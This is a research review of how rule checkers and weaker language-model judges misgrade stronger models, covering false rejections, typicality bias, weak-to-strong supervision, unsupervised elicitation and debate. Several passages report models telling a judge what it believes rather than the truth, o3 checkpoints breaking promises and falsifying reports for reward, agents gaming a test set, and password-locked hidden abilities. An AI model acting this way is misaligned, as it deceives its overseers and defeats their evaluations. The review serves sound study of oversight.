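A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of about 250,000 problems four times. The checker rejected about 226,000 answers that had passed a basic format check. Two language models then compared the rejected answers with the answer key, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) to be correct. A manual check of 200 of those found one mistake.

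The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the abstract presents it as a share of all answers. The false rejection rate is much lower. There were about a million answers, so if nearly all those the checker accepted were correct, it rejected roughly 10% of the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar rate, 10.4%, for a rule checker that made no false acceptances on MATH-500.

Most of these rejections had nothing to do with new ideas. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, as when the key had "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Next came formatting, such as missing spaces, and then notation, such as writing k < −5 for the interval from minus infinity to −5. The checker compares only final answers, so an unusual method can't cause a rejection. A few of the categories are also debatable, since they count 85.71 as correct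 when the key is 600/7.

Xu and colleagues then studied the effect on training, using 5,000 hard problems and two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. Early in training, the checker marked all eight of the model's attempts wrong on about 50% of the problems. That figure was only 35% when language models did the checking. On the other 15% of problems, the model had found a correct answer but learned nothing from it. False rejections therefore do the most harm on hard problems, where the model may get only one of its eight attempts right.

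By the end of training, about half the problems had produced at least one false rejection. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models were exploring more varied formats. But that share is a running total, which can only rise, so it would have grown even if the models' formats had stayed the same. They also give a proof that false rejections slow learning, but they assume in it that a model trained with false rejections is less accurate at every step.

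The paper's remedy, also called TinyV, is a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks every answer the rule checker rejects. It added only 6% to training time.

| Model and reward | Hard-to-check answers | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
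| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

The average gain was 2.6 to 2.8 points, and most of it came from the first test, a set of 250 questions chosen because their answers are hard for rule checkers to grade. Without that test, the gain was only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. But the rule checker graded the other three tests, so it may have hidden some improvement by rejecting correct answers too. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

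Other remedies for false rejections have had similarly small effects. Gupta and Joshi cite one model-based checker that was far more accurate than a rule checker on a fixed set of answers but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

### Weaker language models as the source of reward

Weaker language models supplied worse rewards in the few direct comparisons that Gupta and Joshi review. In one study, the best reward a model reached was 0.70 with a judge of 4 billion parameters and 0.87 with a judge of 30 billion. In another, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Neither study shows which kind of judging error was responsible.

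In a study of medical answers that separates the two kinds of error, a weak judge mainly taught the model to earn credit it didn't deserve. The judge checked answers against a list of criteria, and a panel of leading models provided the reference verdicts. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the criteria that answers had failed and wrongly rejected 6.8% of those they had met. During training, the model began to get credit for criteria it had previously missed, and the undeserved share of this new credit rose from 39% to 65%. This trend did not appear with a strong judge.

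False rejections could still have shaped what the model learned. A model rarely repeats an answer that gets no reward, so the kind of answer a judge rejects may disappear early in training. The judge's measured false rejection rate would then fall because the model had stopped writing such answers, as happened with the checker that rejected English.

### A preference for typical text in human ratings

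Human ratings can also favour familiar answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it helps explain mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving the same few answers. They measure how typical a text is by the probability that a base model gives it, and assume that

reward = true quality + α × log-probability under the base model

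where α is the strength of the bias. They estimated α from HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for both correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating.

Raters preferred the more probable answer more often than chance would predict. The estimate of α, which measures the strength of this preference, was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B's base model and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5's. These values imply that, between two otherwise equal answers, raters will find the one with half the perplexity more helpful about 60% of the time.

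Two answers with equal ratings for correctness aren't necessarily equally good, though. A clearer answer may be both more helpful and easier to predict, and raters who prefer it for its clarity would raise the estimate of bias. Zhang and colleagues also tested four other collections with five base models, and found that the preferred answer was the more typical one 54–62% of the time. They could not control for correctness in those collections, and the ratings in one came from GPT-4 rather than people. None of the data show whether less capable raters have a stronger bias.

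### How the bias would sharpen a trained model

Training on human preferences usually combines two aims. The model should earn a high reward, but its probabilities should stay close to the base model's. A number β sets how much the second aim counts. The best compromise has a known form:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Substituting the biased reward turns the typicality term into a power of the base probability, so

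new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which exaggerates the differences between likely and unlikely answers. Suppose two equally good answers have base probabilities of 80% and 20%. Without the bias, training doesn't change these probabilities. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the probabilities become 94% and 6%.

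By the same formula, training makes the less typical answer more likely relative to the other only if its advantage in true quality exceeds α times the difference in log-probability (about 1.39 in this example). If its advantage is smaller, the better answer becomes rarer than it was in the base model because it is unfamiliar.

The measured α doesn't fit directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the exponent would be 1 + α/(200β), which is much closer to 1. The effect can still be large. If α is 0.57, β is 0.1, and one of two equally good answers has half the perplexity of the other, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 50 compared with the base model.

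### Other reasons why answers become more typical

Models can lose variety even without a preference for typical text. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that the training objective itself often favours a model that gives only a few answers. For example, in the formula above, with no typicality bias and a β of 0.02, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher than a rival's becomes about 150 times as likely relative to that rival as it was before training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the same problem to the aim of maximizing average reward.

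Disagreement among raters can have a similar effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of raters have different preferences, standard methods amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. A model could then stop giving an unusual answer because only a minority liked it, even if nobody disliked it for being unusual.

The timing of the loss also suggests that preference data is not the only cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through the same three stages of training. One line lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences, and the other lost most of it in the preference stage that followed. This agrees with Nik Khah and Bahreini, whose models wrote more predictable stories after supervised fine-tuning, while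 their preferences as judges barely changed.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also links the loss of variety to training models to follow instructions. When asked to choose among equally likely options, models gave the same one in more than 94% of attempts. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give more varied answers than the data they should match.

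A model can lose methods in training even when its judge is perfect. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews evidence that training on checkable answers makes a single attempt more accurate but can lower the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. The model concentrates on correct answers that were already likely under the base model. One reason may be that rare methods are sampled too seldom to earn much reward. A method that the model uses in 5% of its attempts appears in only about a third of groups of eight attempts. The loss of an unfamiliar method therefore doesn't by itself show that the judge rejected it.

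Training may make unusual answers rarer without removing them. Zhang and colleagues asked trained models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, and in one comparison it recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. When asked directly to name a US state, models repeatedly named a few, such as California and Texas. But the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the states closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text.

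## Can a stronger model be led to report what its judge does not know?

Training can make a model stop giving an answer it still knows. When a judge rewards the answers it believes, and it believes a wrong one, a model that knows the right answer can get more reward by giving the judge's answer instead.

In the puzzle about two bags of coloured balls, the chance of a match is 1/3, but the judge, GPT-4o, calculated 1/5. Suppose a stronger model can solve the puzzle and predict the judge's mistake, and the judge accepts only answers that match its own. The stronger model could give either the correct answer or the one the judge would give. The table assumes the stronger model can answer every question correctly and the judge is wrong on 10 of 100 training questions.

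| | Report what is true | Report what the judge would think |
|---|---|---|
| The puzzle | 1/3, no reward | 1/5, full reward |
| All 100 training questions | rewarded on 90 | rewarded on 100 |
| Only the 90 questions the judge gets right | rewarded on 90 | rewarded on 90 |
| New questions the judge gets wrong | correct answers | the judge's mistakes |

A weaker judge's errors create this incentive because they follow patterns that a model can learn; random errors wouldn't. The incentive is smaller if the judge sometimes accepts a correct answer it couldn't have found. Zhou and colleagues' judges accepted about half of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, so a truthful model would still earn about half the reward on those problems.

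### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes these two policies with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. One plan might leave a fake in place of the diamond, while the video still shows a diamond on its pedestal. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense know about the swap.

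Suppose its developers add a "reporter", a part of the model that answers people's questions about what is happening, and train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. One possible reporter, the direct translator, puts what the system knows into human terms. It answers no when asked whether the diamond is still there after the swap. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the video, so it answers yes.

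Both reporters give the same answers in the simple cases, so the training data can't distinguish them. If people mislabel even one case, the human simulator fits the data better, because it copies the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work in every case they can think of, so one plausible failure, such as the human simulator, is enough for them to reject a method. They don't claim that training would produce the simulator. Which reporter a real model would learn depends partly on which is easier to learn. The system already has to understand what is happening in the vault, so translating that understanding into answers might be simplest. But if the system has also learned to predict people well, predicting their beliefs might be just as simple.

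### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this question using a small model in place of the human judge. They trained the small model, called the supervisor, on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on true labels and treated its accuracy as the upper limit for the student.

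Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero. The supervisor works like a judge that grades against its own answers, so each of its mistakes trains the student to give a wrong answer.

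All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | PGR after ordinary training on the supervisor's labels |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size |
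| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred | about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Students almost always did better than their supervisors, so they must have given some correct answers that their supervisors would have marked wrong. This is good evidence that a weaker judge doesn't necessarily limit a stronger model to the judge's level. However, the students did worst at predicting people's preferences, which is the task a reward model performs when it judges answers. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback may work poorly for models much more capable than people.

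The students also copied some of the supervisor's errors. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 80, at least ten of those agreements are shared mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found that students agreed with the supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right. A student might have made some of these mistakes anyway, but when the supervisor was much weaker, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. This suggests that the student had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 points on the preference task and 15 on the language questions, but finding that moment requires true labels.

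Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also assumes that the student's confident predictions tend to be right, which may not hold when the student shares a common human misconception.

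Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, which is some evidence against the human simulator. But there was no special reason to expect these students to be good at predicting a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human mistakes much more easily, because they will have learned from vast amounts of human writing. The students' pretraining data also probably contained the correct answers to many of the test questions in some form, which would make those answers easier to bring out than knowledge no person has written down.

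In early experiments, students also recovered more of the gap when the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate. A judge that always rejects one recognizable method makes an error that is easy to imitate, so a penalty on unfamiliar methods could do more damage than these results suggest.

### Later work on weak supervision

The supervisor's errors also limit the student in theoretical work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits on the student to the weak model and the training objective. It recommends using a supervisor whose confidence matches its accuracy and not training the student for too long. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) adds that the quality of the questions matters as well as that of the labels.

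*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reported a far higher PGR. In its experiment, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on pairs of chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

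One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 78%, resembles correcting a judge's scores using its error rates. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to wrongly accept or reject each example, using clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model agrees. It then combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's judgment, giving the label less weight where the supervisor seems unreliable.

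The 97% probably overstates how well the methods would do on new data. The agents could score their predictions on the test set as often as they liked. Some tried different random seeds and kept the models that happened to score best. Some changed one prediction at a time and used the change in the score to work out the true label. On mathematics, agents also noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. Choosing that answer raises the score without using the supervisor, but it would reject a correct answer that few attempts had reached.

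The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming data that the agents had not used. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When they applied the method that estimates error rates to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could be chance, so near-complete recovery has so far been shown only in small models. They suspect that they elicited the larger model's opinion poorly by asking it to choose between A and B without reasoning.

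### Labels the model finds predictable

Developers could also drop the outside judge altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model produce its own labels and then trained it on them. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict one another. The score for a set of labels is

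score = α × Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where Σ means adding up over all the examples, P is the probability the model assigns, and α sets the weight of predictability.

For example, take four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Only one claim in each pair can be true, so there are four ways to label them. The labels that favour honesty and correct code score highest, because a model that has learned the concept of harmlessness can use one pair's labels to predict the other's. Without the check for contradictions, giving every claim the same label could also score well, because each label would be easy to predict.

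Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM builds one gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the existing labels.
3. It fixes any contradictions, changing earlier labels if that improves the score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

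With the settings Wen and colleagues used, if a change lowers the score by 2, the search would keep it about 82% of the time at the start but only about 21% after 1,000 steps. Keeping such changes early on helps the search escape from a poor set of starting labels.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after training on different labels.

| Task | True labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels |
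|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Checking answers that may repeat misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Choosing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The blog task comes closest to a weaker judge supervising a stronger model. Five people chose correctly only 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have taught the model many mistakes. ICM almost matched training on the true labels without using any human labels.

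Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, then used that reward model to train an assistant. The assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming. These scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, which could have underrated correct but unfamiliar answers.

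### When something is easier to predict than the truth

ICM can find only concepts that stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, which is unsurprising because no method could have guessed this arbitrary preference from the poems alone.

It would be worse if the model knew the truth but could predict popular beliefs more easily. Suppose most people are wrong about ten of 100 claims. Labels that follow the truth and labels that follow popular belief could both be coherent. If the model gives each true label a probability of 0.90 on average and each popular one 0.95, the log probabilities sum to about −10.5 and −5.1. ICM would choose the popular labels and mark the ten unfamiliar but correct conclusions as wrong. The result could again be a human simulator, even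 with no human judge.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why coherence often helps. When true labels are scarce, many rules fit them, and choosing the most coherent set of labels means choosing the set that is simplest to describe, given what the pretrained model has learned. This assumes that the pretrained model is the best available guide to what is probable. Coherence is therefore a good default, but the model can still be wrong about a particular answer that is surprising and true.

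ICM's high score on TruthfulQA may not show that truth wins over popular misconceptions. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that the test leaked information about the true labels. The check for contradictions required all the false answers to a question to get the same label, so if the model recognized one as obviously false, the check marked the others false too.

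Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods worked nearly as well. Showing the model a few examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between giving it no examples and giving it many with true labels. Feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples, while removing contradictions, recovered 83–100%. Much of the original improvement may therefore have come from making the task clear to the model. When they ran ICM on the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and someone without true labels would not have known when to stop it.

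In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) directly tested what happens when something else competes with the truth, using the method of feeding predictions back and several methods that look for truth in a model's internal activity. Each mathematics problem came with a correct and a wrong solution, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, probably because these differences were less salient to the model.

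Another test used political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate, the output of nearly every method matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. The methods' confidence was also about as high on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics.

These tests used Llama 3.1 models that answered without reasoning first, so a stronger model might separate truth from leaning more easily. But Canavan and colleagues point out that the failure would go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has true labels to compare. A developer would see a coherent set of labels with no sign that they tracked something other than the truth.

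### Does reinforcement learning make models follow the grader?

Whether a model hides what it knows depends partly on whether it aims for what the judge rewards. Behaviour alone usually can't show this, because a model that aims for its grader's reward and one that aims to help its users act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

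The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If both copies write code in the grader's preferred style, the model prioritizes the grader's preference over the users'. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, the same result could have come from a model that treated it as the users' preference too.

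The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

gap = logit(rate of a style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − logit(rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

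They then tested the model's honesty by making it promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, gave a similar result. In both tests, the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

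This makes it more plausible that a strong model would give a judge's wrong answer if it knew what the judge believed. But none of these tasks had a judge who was mistaken about a fact, and the models learned the grader's preferences from documents. In ordinary training, a model would have to work out the judge's mistakes from its rewards, which is harder.

The growth in the gap was also uneven, clear on short Python tasks and on the coding task with the promise, but smaller and uncertain on two other main tests. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run, mostly with short and simple coding tasks. The o3 versions they tested had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. But a separate comparison supports the link to reward. On one coding style, training gpt-oss-120b in a way that taught it to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's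 preference from 33 to 86 points.

### A hidden answer or a missing one

A model that answers 1/5 to the puzzle may be hiding the correct answer, or may never have learned to find it. It may also be able to find it by a method that it now rarely uses. The explanations predict different results in further tests:

| Why the model answers 1/5 | If it comes to believe that the judge has a correct answer key | If it makes many attempts |
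|---|---|---|
| It knows the answer is 1/3 but predicts that the judge will reject it | it switches to 1/3 | it keeps answering 1/5 while its belief about the judge stays the same |
| It rarely uses the method that works | it mostly still answers 1/5 | it sometimes answers 1/3 |
| It never learned a method that works | it still answers 1/5 or guesses | it answers 1/3 only by luck |

A low PGR doesn't distinguish these cases, because training on true labels may teach the large model something new as well as bring out what it already knows. Shrivastava and colleagues found that increasing the training data from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples raised accuracy by about ten points when they trained on true labels, but mostly didn't help the unsupervised methods. They think the larger training runs probably taught the model new things. So part of the gap that a weakly supervised student fails to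 recover may reflect knowledge it never had.

Burns and colleagues offer better evidence that some knowledge survives. They used true labels to fit a simple classifier to the large model's internal activity. The classifier was 72% accurate before the model had any further training and 78% accurate after the model had trained on a weak supervisor's labels. A model trained fully on true labels was 82% accurate. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answer easier to read from the model's internal activity. But a classifier fitted to true labels can also learn a little about the task itself, and the method needs true labels, which a weaker judge lacks.

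Reinforcement learning with poor rewards can also fail to teach a model a skill. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that models whose training rewards quickly stopped rising had memorized answers, and that their reasoning didn't justify the correct answers they gave. Models learned to solve new problems only if they had first trained on worked examples of explicit reasoning. If a model has only memorized answers, promising it that the judge will accept unusual ones would not help.

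In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then tested whether further training could bring out the hidden ability without it. Because the researchers had hidden the ability themselves, they knew that poor performance without the password was not due to a lack of ability.

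Further training often unlocked these models easily, which is some evidence that a model would struggle to hide an ability from developers who have good examples or can judge its answers. But according to the presentation of *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, a real model might never show its hidden ability, leaving reinforcement learning with nothing to reward. And if the judge rejects the correct answer when it does appear, training with that judge would teach the model to keep hiding it.

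## Which methods help a weaker judge credit an answer it could not have found?

When developers can't find a judge strong enough to recognize a correct answer, they can make the judge's task easier. They can show the judge a reference answer or an objection to check, train the model to write solutions that are simpler to follow, or send doubtful answers to an expert. Some of these methods reduce false rejections but also make the judge accept more wrong answers.

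### Reference answers

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference answer helps a judge on questions it can't answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then judged the same answers.

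The table shows how well three of the judges agreed with the human marks when they graded one answer at a time. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement.

| Judge | Questions the judge had answered | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
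| Llama 3.3 70B | correctly | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrongly | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | correctly | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrongly | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, all three judges were little better than chance on questions they had failed to answer correctly themselves. An expert's reference solved most of the problem. With one, Qwen 2.5 7B judged better than GPT-4o did without one, although GPT-4o had answered 68% of the finance questions correctly and Qwen only 46%. Kappa combines false rejections and false acceptances, but Krumdick and colleagues also counted them separately. On average, expert references reduced both.

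Judges given expert references that had been edited to be wrong accepted few wrong answers but rejected many correct ones. A reference taken from an unrelated question didn't have this effect. Wrong references also occur without deliberate editing. The 40 MT-Bench questions came with references written by GPT-4, and 15 of those references were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

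A model's answer can serve as the reference if a person has checked it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges reached a kappa of 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers as references, and 0.69 with the experts' answers.

Even a correct reference can fail if the judge doesn't believe it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges factual questions with deliberately false references. The judges' task was to grade answers by the reference, but only half the answers matched it, and the other half were true. On science questions with a randomly chosen false reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Llama scored lower because it graded mostly by its own beliefs, accepting a larger share of the answers that contradicted the reference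 than of those that matched it.

These references were false, so a judge that overruled them was right about the facts. But to a judge with a mistaken belief, a true reference that contradicts that belief looks just like a false one. Krumdick and colleagues' judges mostly did follow references on questions they had failed, perhaps because they were less sure of their answers to finance problems than of well-known scientific facts. Consistent with this, judges in the other study followed false references more often when the references were plausible. Newer judges may also be better at following references. GPT-5's accuracy on the same science questions fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

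Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that a reference helped on questions with a single answer but did harm on news summaries, where many different summaries are acceptable. When a judge was shown the original article, a larger share of its complaints pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as faults, which would penalize any good summary that chose other details.

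Seeing the article itself helped judges far more than seeing a second summary. On a collection of claims with source documents, seeing the source raised three judges' balanced accuracy from 57–59% to 78–80%. The judges scored similarly even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, judges found 98% as many errors as with all of it. A stronger model could therefore help a weaker judge by pointing to the passage that supports its answer, but this can't work for a new argument, which has no source.

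### When nobody knows the answer

Reference answers can't help a judge when a model is the first to answer a question, because nobody else knows the correct answer yet. Another model's answer could serve as the reference, but someone would have to verify it first, which is the task the judge was supposed to do.

Experts can sometimes work out the answer afterwards, as the physicists behind *TheoPhysEval* did when they rechecked their own solutions, but this is slow. Each of the finance questions took about an hour to write and verify, and research problems can take far longer. Developers can still measure how often a judge errs on questions with known answers. But Zhou and colleagues' judges rejected far more correct answers on hard problems than on easy ones, so this error rate may be lower than the rate on questions people can't answer.

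### Debate

A debate gives the judge arguments to check instead of another answer to compare with. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests a version with two copies of a stronger model, a proposer and a critic. The proposer writes an answer, the critic decides whether it agrees, and both argue for their positions over two rounds. A weaker judge reads everything and decides whether the answer is correct. For comparison, the judge also grades each answer on its own and with only the proposer's defence.

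The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. Hidden tests and grids determined which answers were correct. The paper reports errors as shares of all answers, so the rates below are estimates based on those shares and each proposer's accuracy.

| Proposer and judge | Correct answers rejected: alone / with defence / debate | Wrong answers accepted: alone / with defence / debate |
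|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 17% / 1% / 0% | 36% / 49% / 22% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 35% / 4% / 1% | 40% / 70% / 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 6% / 5% / 5% | 65% / 61% / 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 5% / 7% / 5% | 40% / 42% / 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 21% / 16% / 12% | 32% / 38% / 43% |

The first row is good evidence that a judge can credit answers it could not have found. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% on its own. At least four fifths of Pro's correct answers were therefore to puzzles the judge had failed, and with debate the judge rejected none of them.

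Judges that saw only an answer to a puzzle tried to work out the rule themselves, and sometimes they settled on a wrong rule and rejected the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found the same failure in mathematics. When the proposer explained its rule, the judge could test it against the puzzle's examples, which is much easier than finding the rule.

But the proposer's defence also made both puzzle judges accept more wrong answers. Opus 4.5 accepted 40% of wrong answers when it saw the answer alone and 70% when it also read the defence. The critic's objections lowered the rate to 47%, still above the original 40%. On all three pairs where debate helped, a single message from the critic worked about as well as the full debate.

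For the first Qwen pair, the critic mostly made up for the judge's weakness. The paper scores judges with a measure that gives correct and wrong verdicts equal weight, where 1 is perfect. When judges saw only the answer, the weak judge scored 0.66 and a judge as strong as the debaters scored 0.80. With debate, the weak judge scored 0.83 and the strong one 0.84.

For the last two pairs, debate was no better overall than the proposer's defence. In the final row, false rejections fell by almost half compared with the answer alone, but false acceptances rose by about ten points, so the judge mainly became more lenient. The paper offers two reasons. In these pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's argument without checking it. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program fails when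 the input is 0, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0. With only five pairs, though, other differences between the models could also explain where debate worked.

A critic can also cause false rejections. Critics objected to a correct answer in under 2% of puzzle debates and 3–11% of programming debates. One critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that updates a counter, and reported that the program gave the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the trace.

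Judges also reported faults that did not exist. Qwen3.5-35B rejected a program that both debaters had correctly called sound, citing a bug in one line that the line just above it prevents. Its prompt included instructions to be sceptical and to construct its own tests. With a simpler prompt, its score when it saw only the answers rose from 0.66 to 0.75, while its score with debate hardly changed. Telling a weak judge to be stricter can make it worse, unless it has a specific objection to check.

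All of these tasks have answers that a program can check. It is not yet known whether a critic would help as much with a research plan or an essay, where objections are harder to settle.

### Answers written to be easier to check

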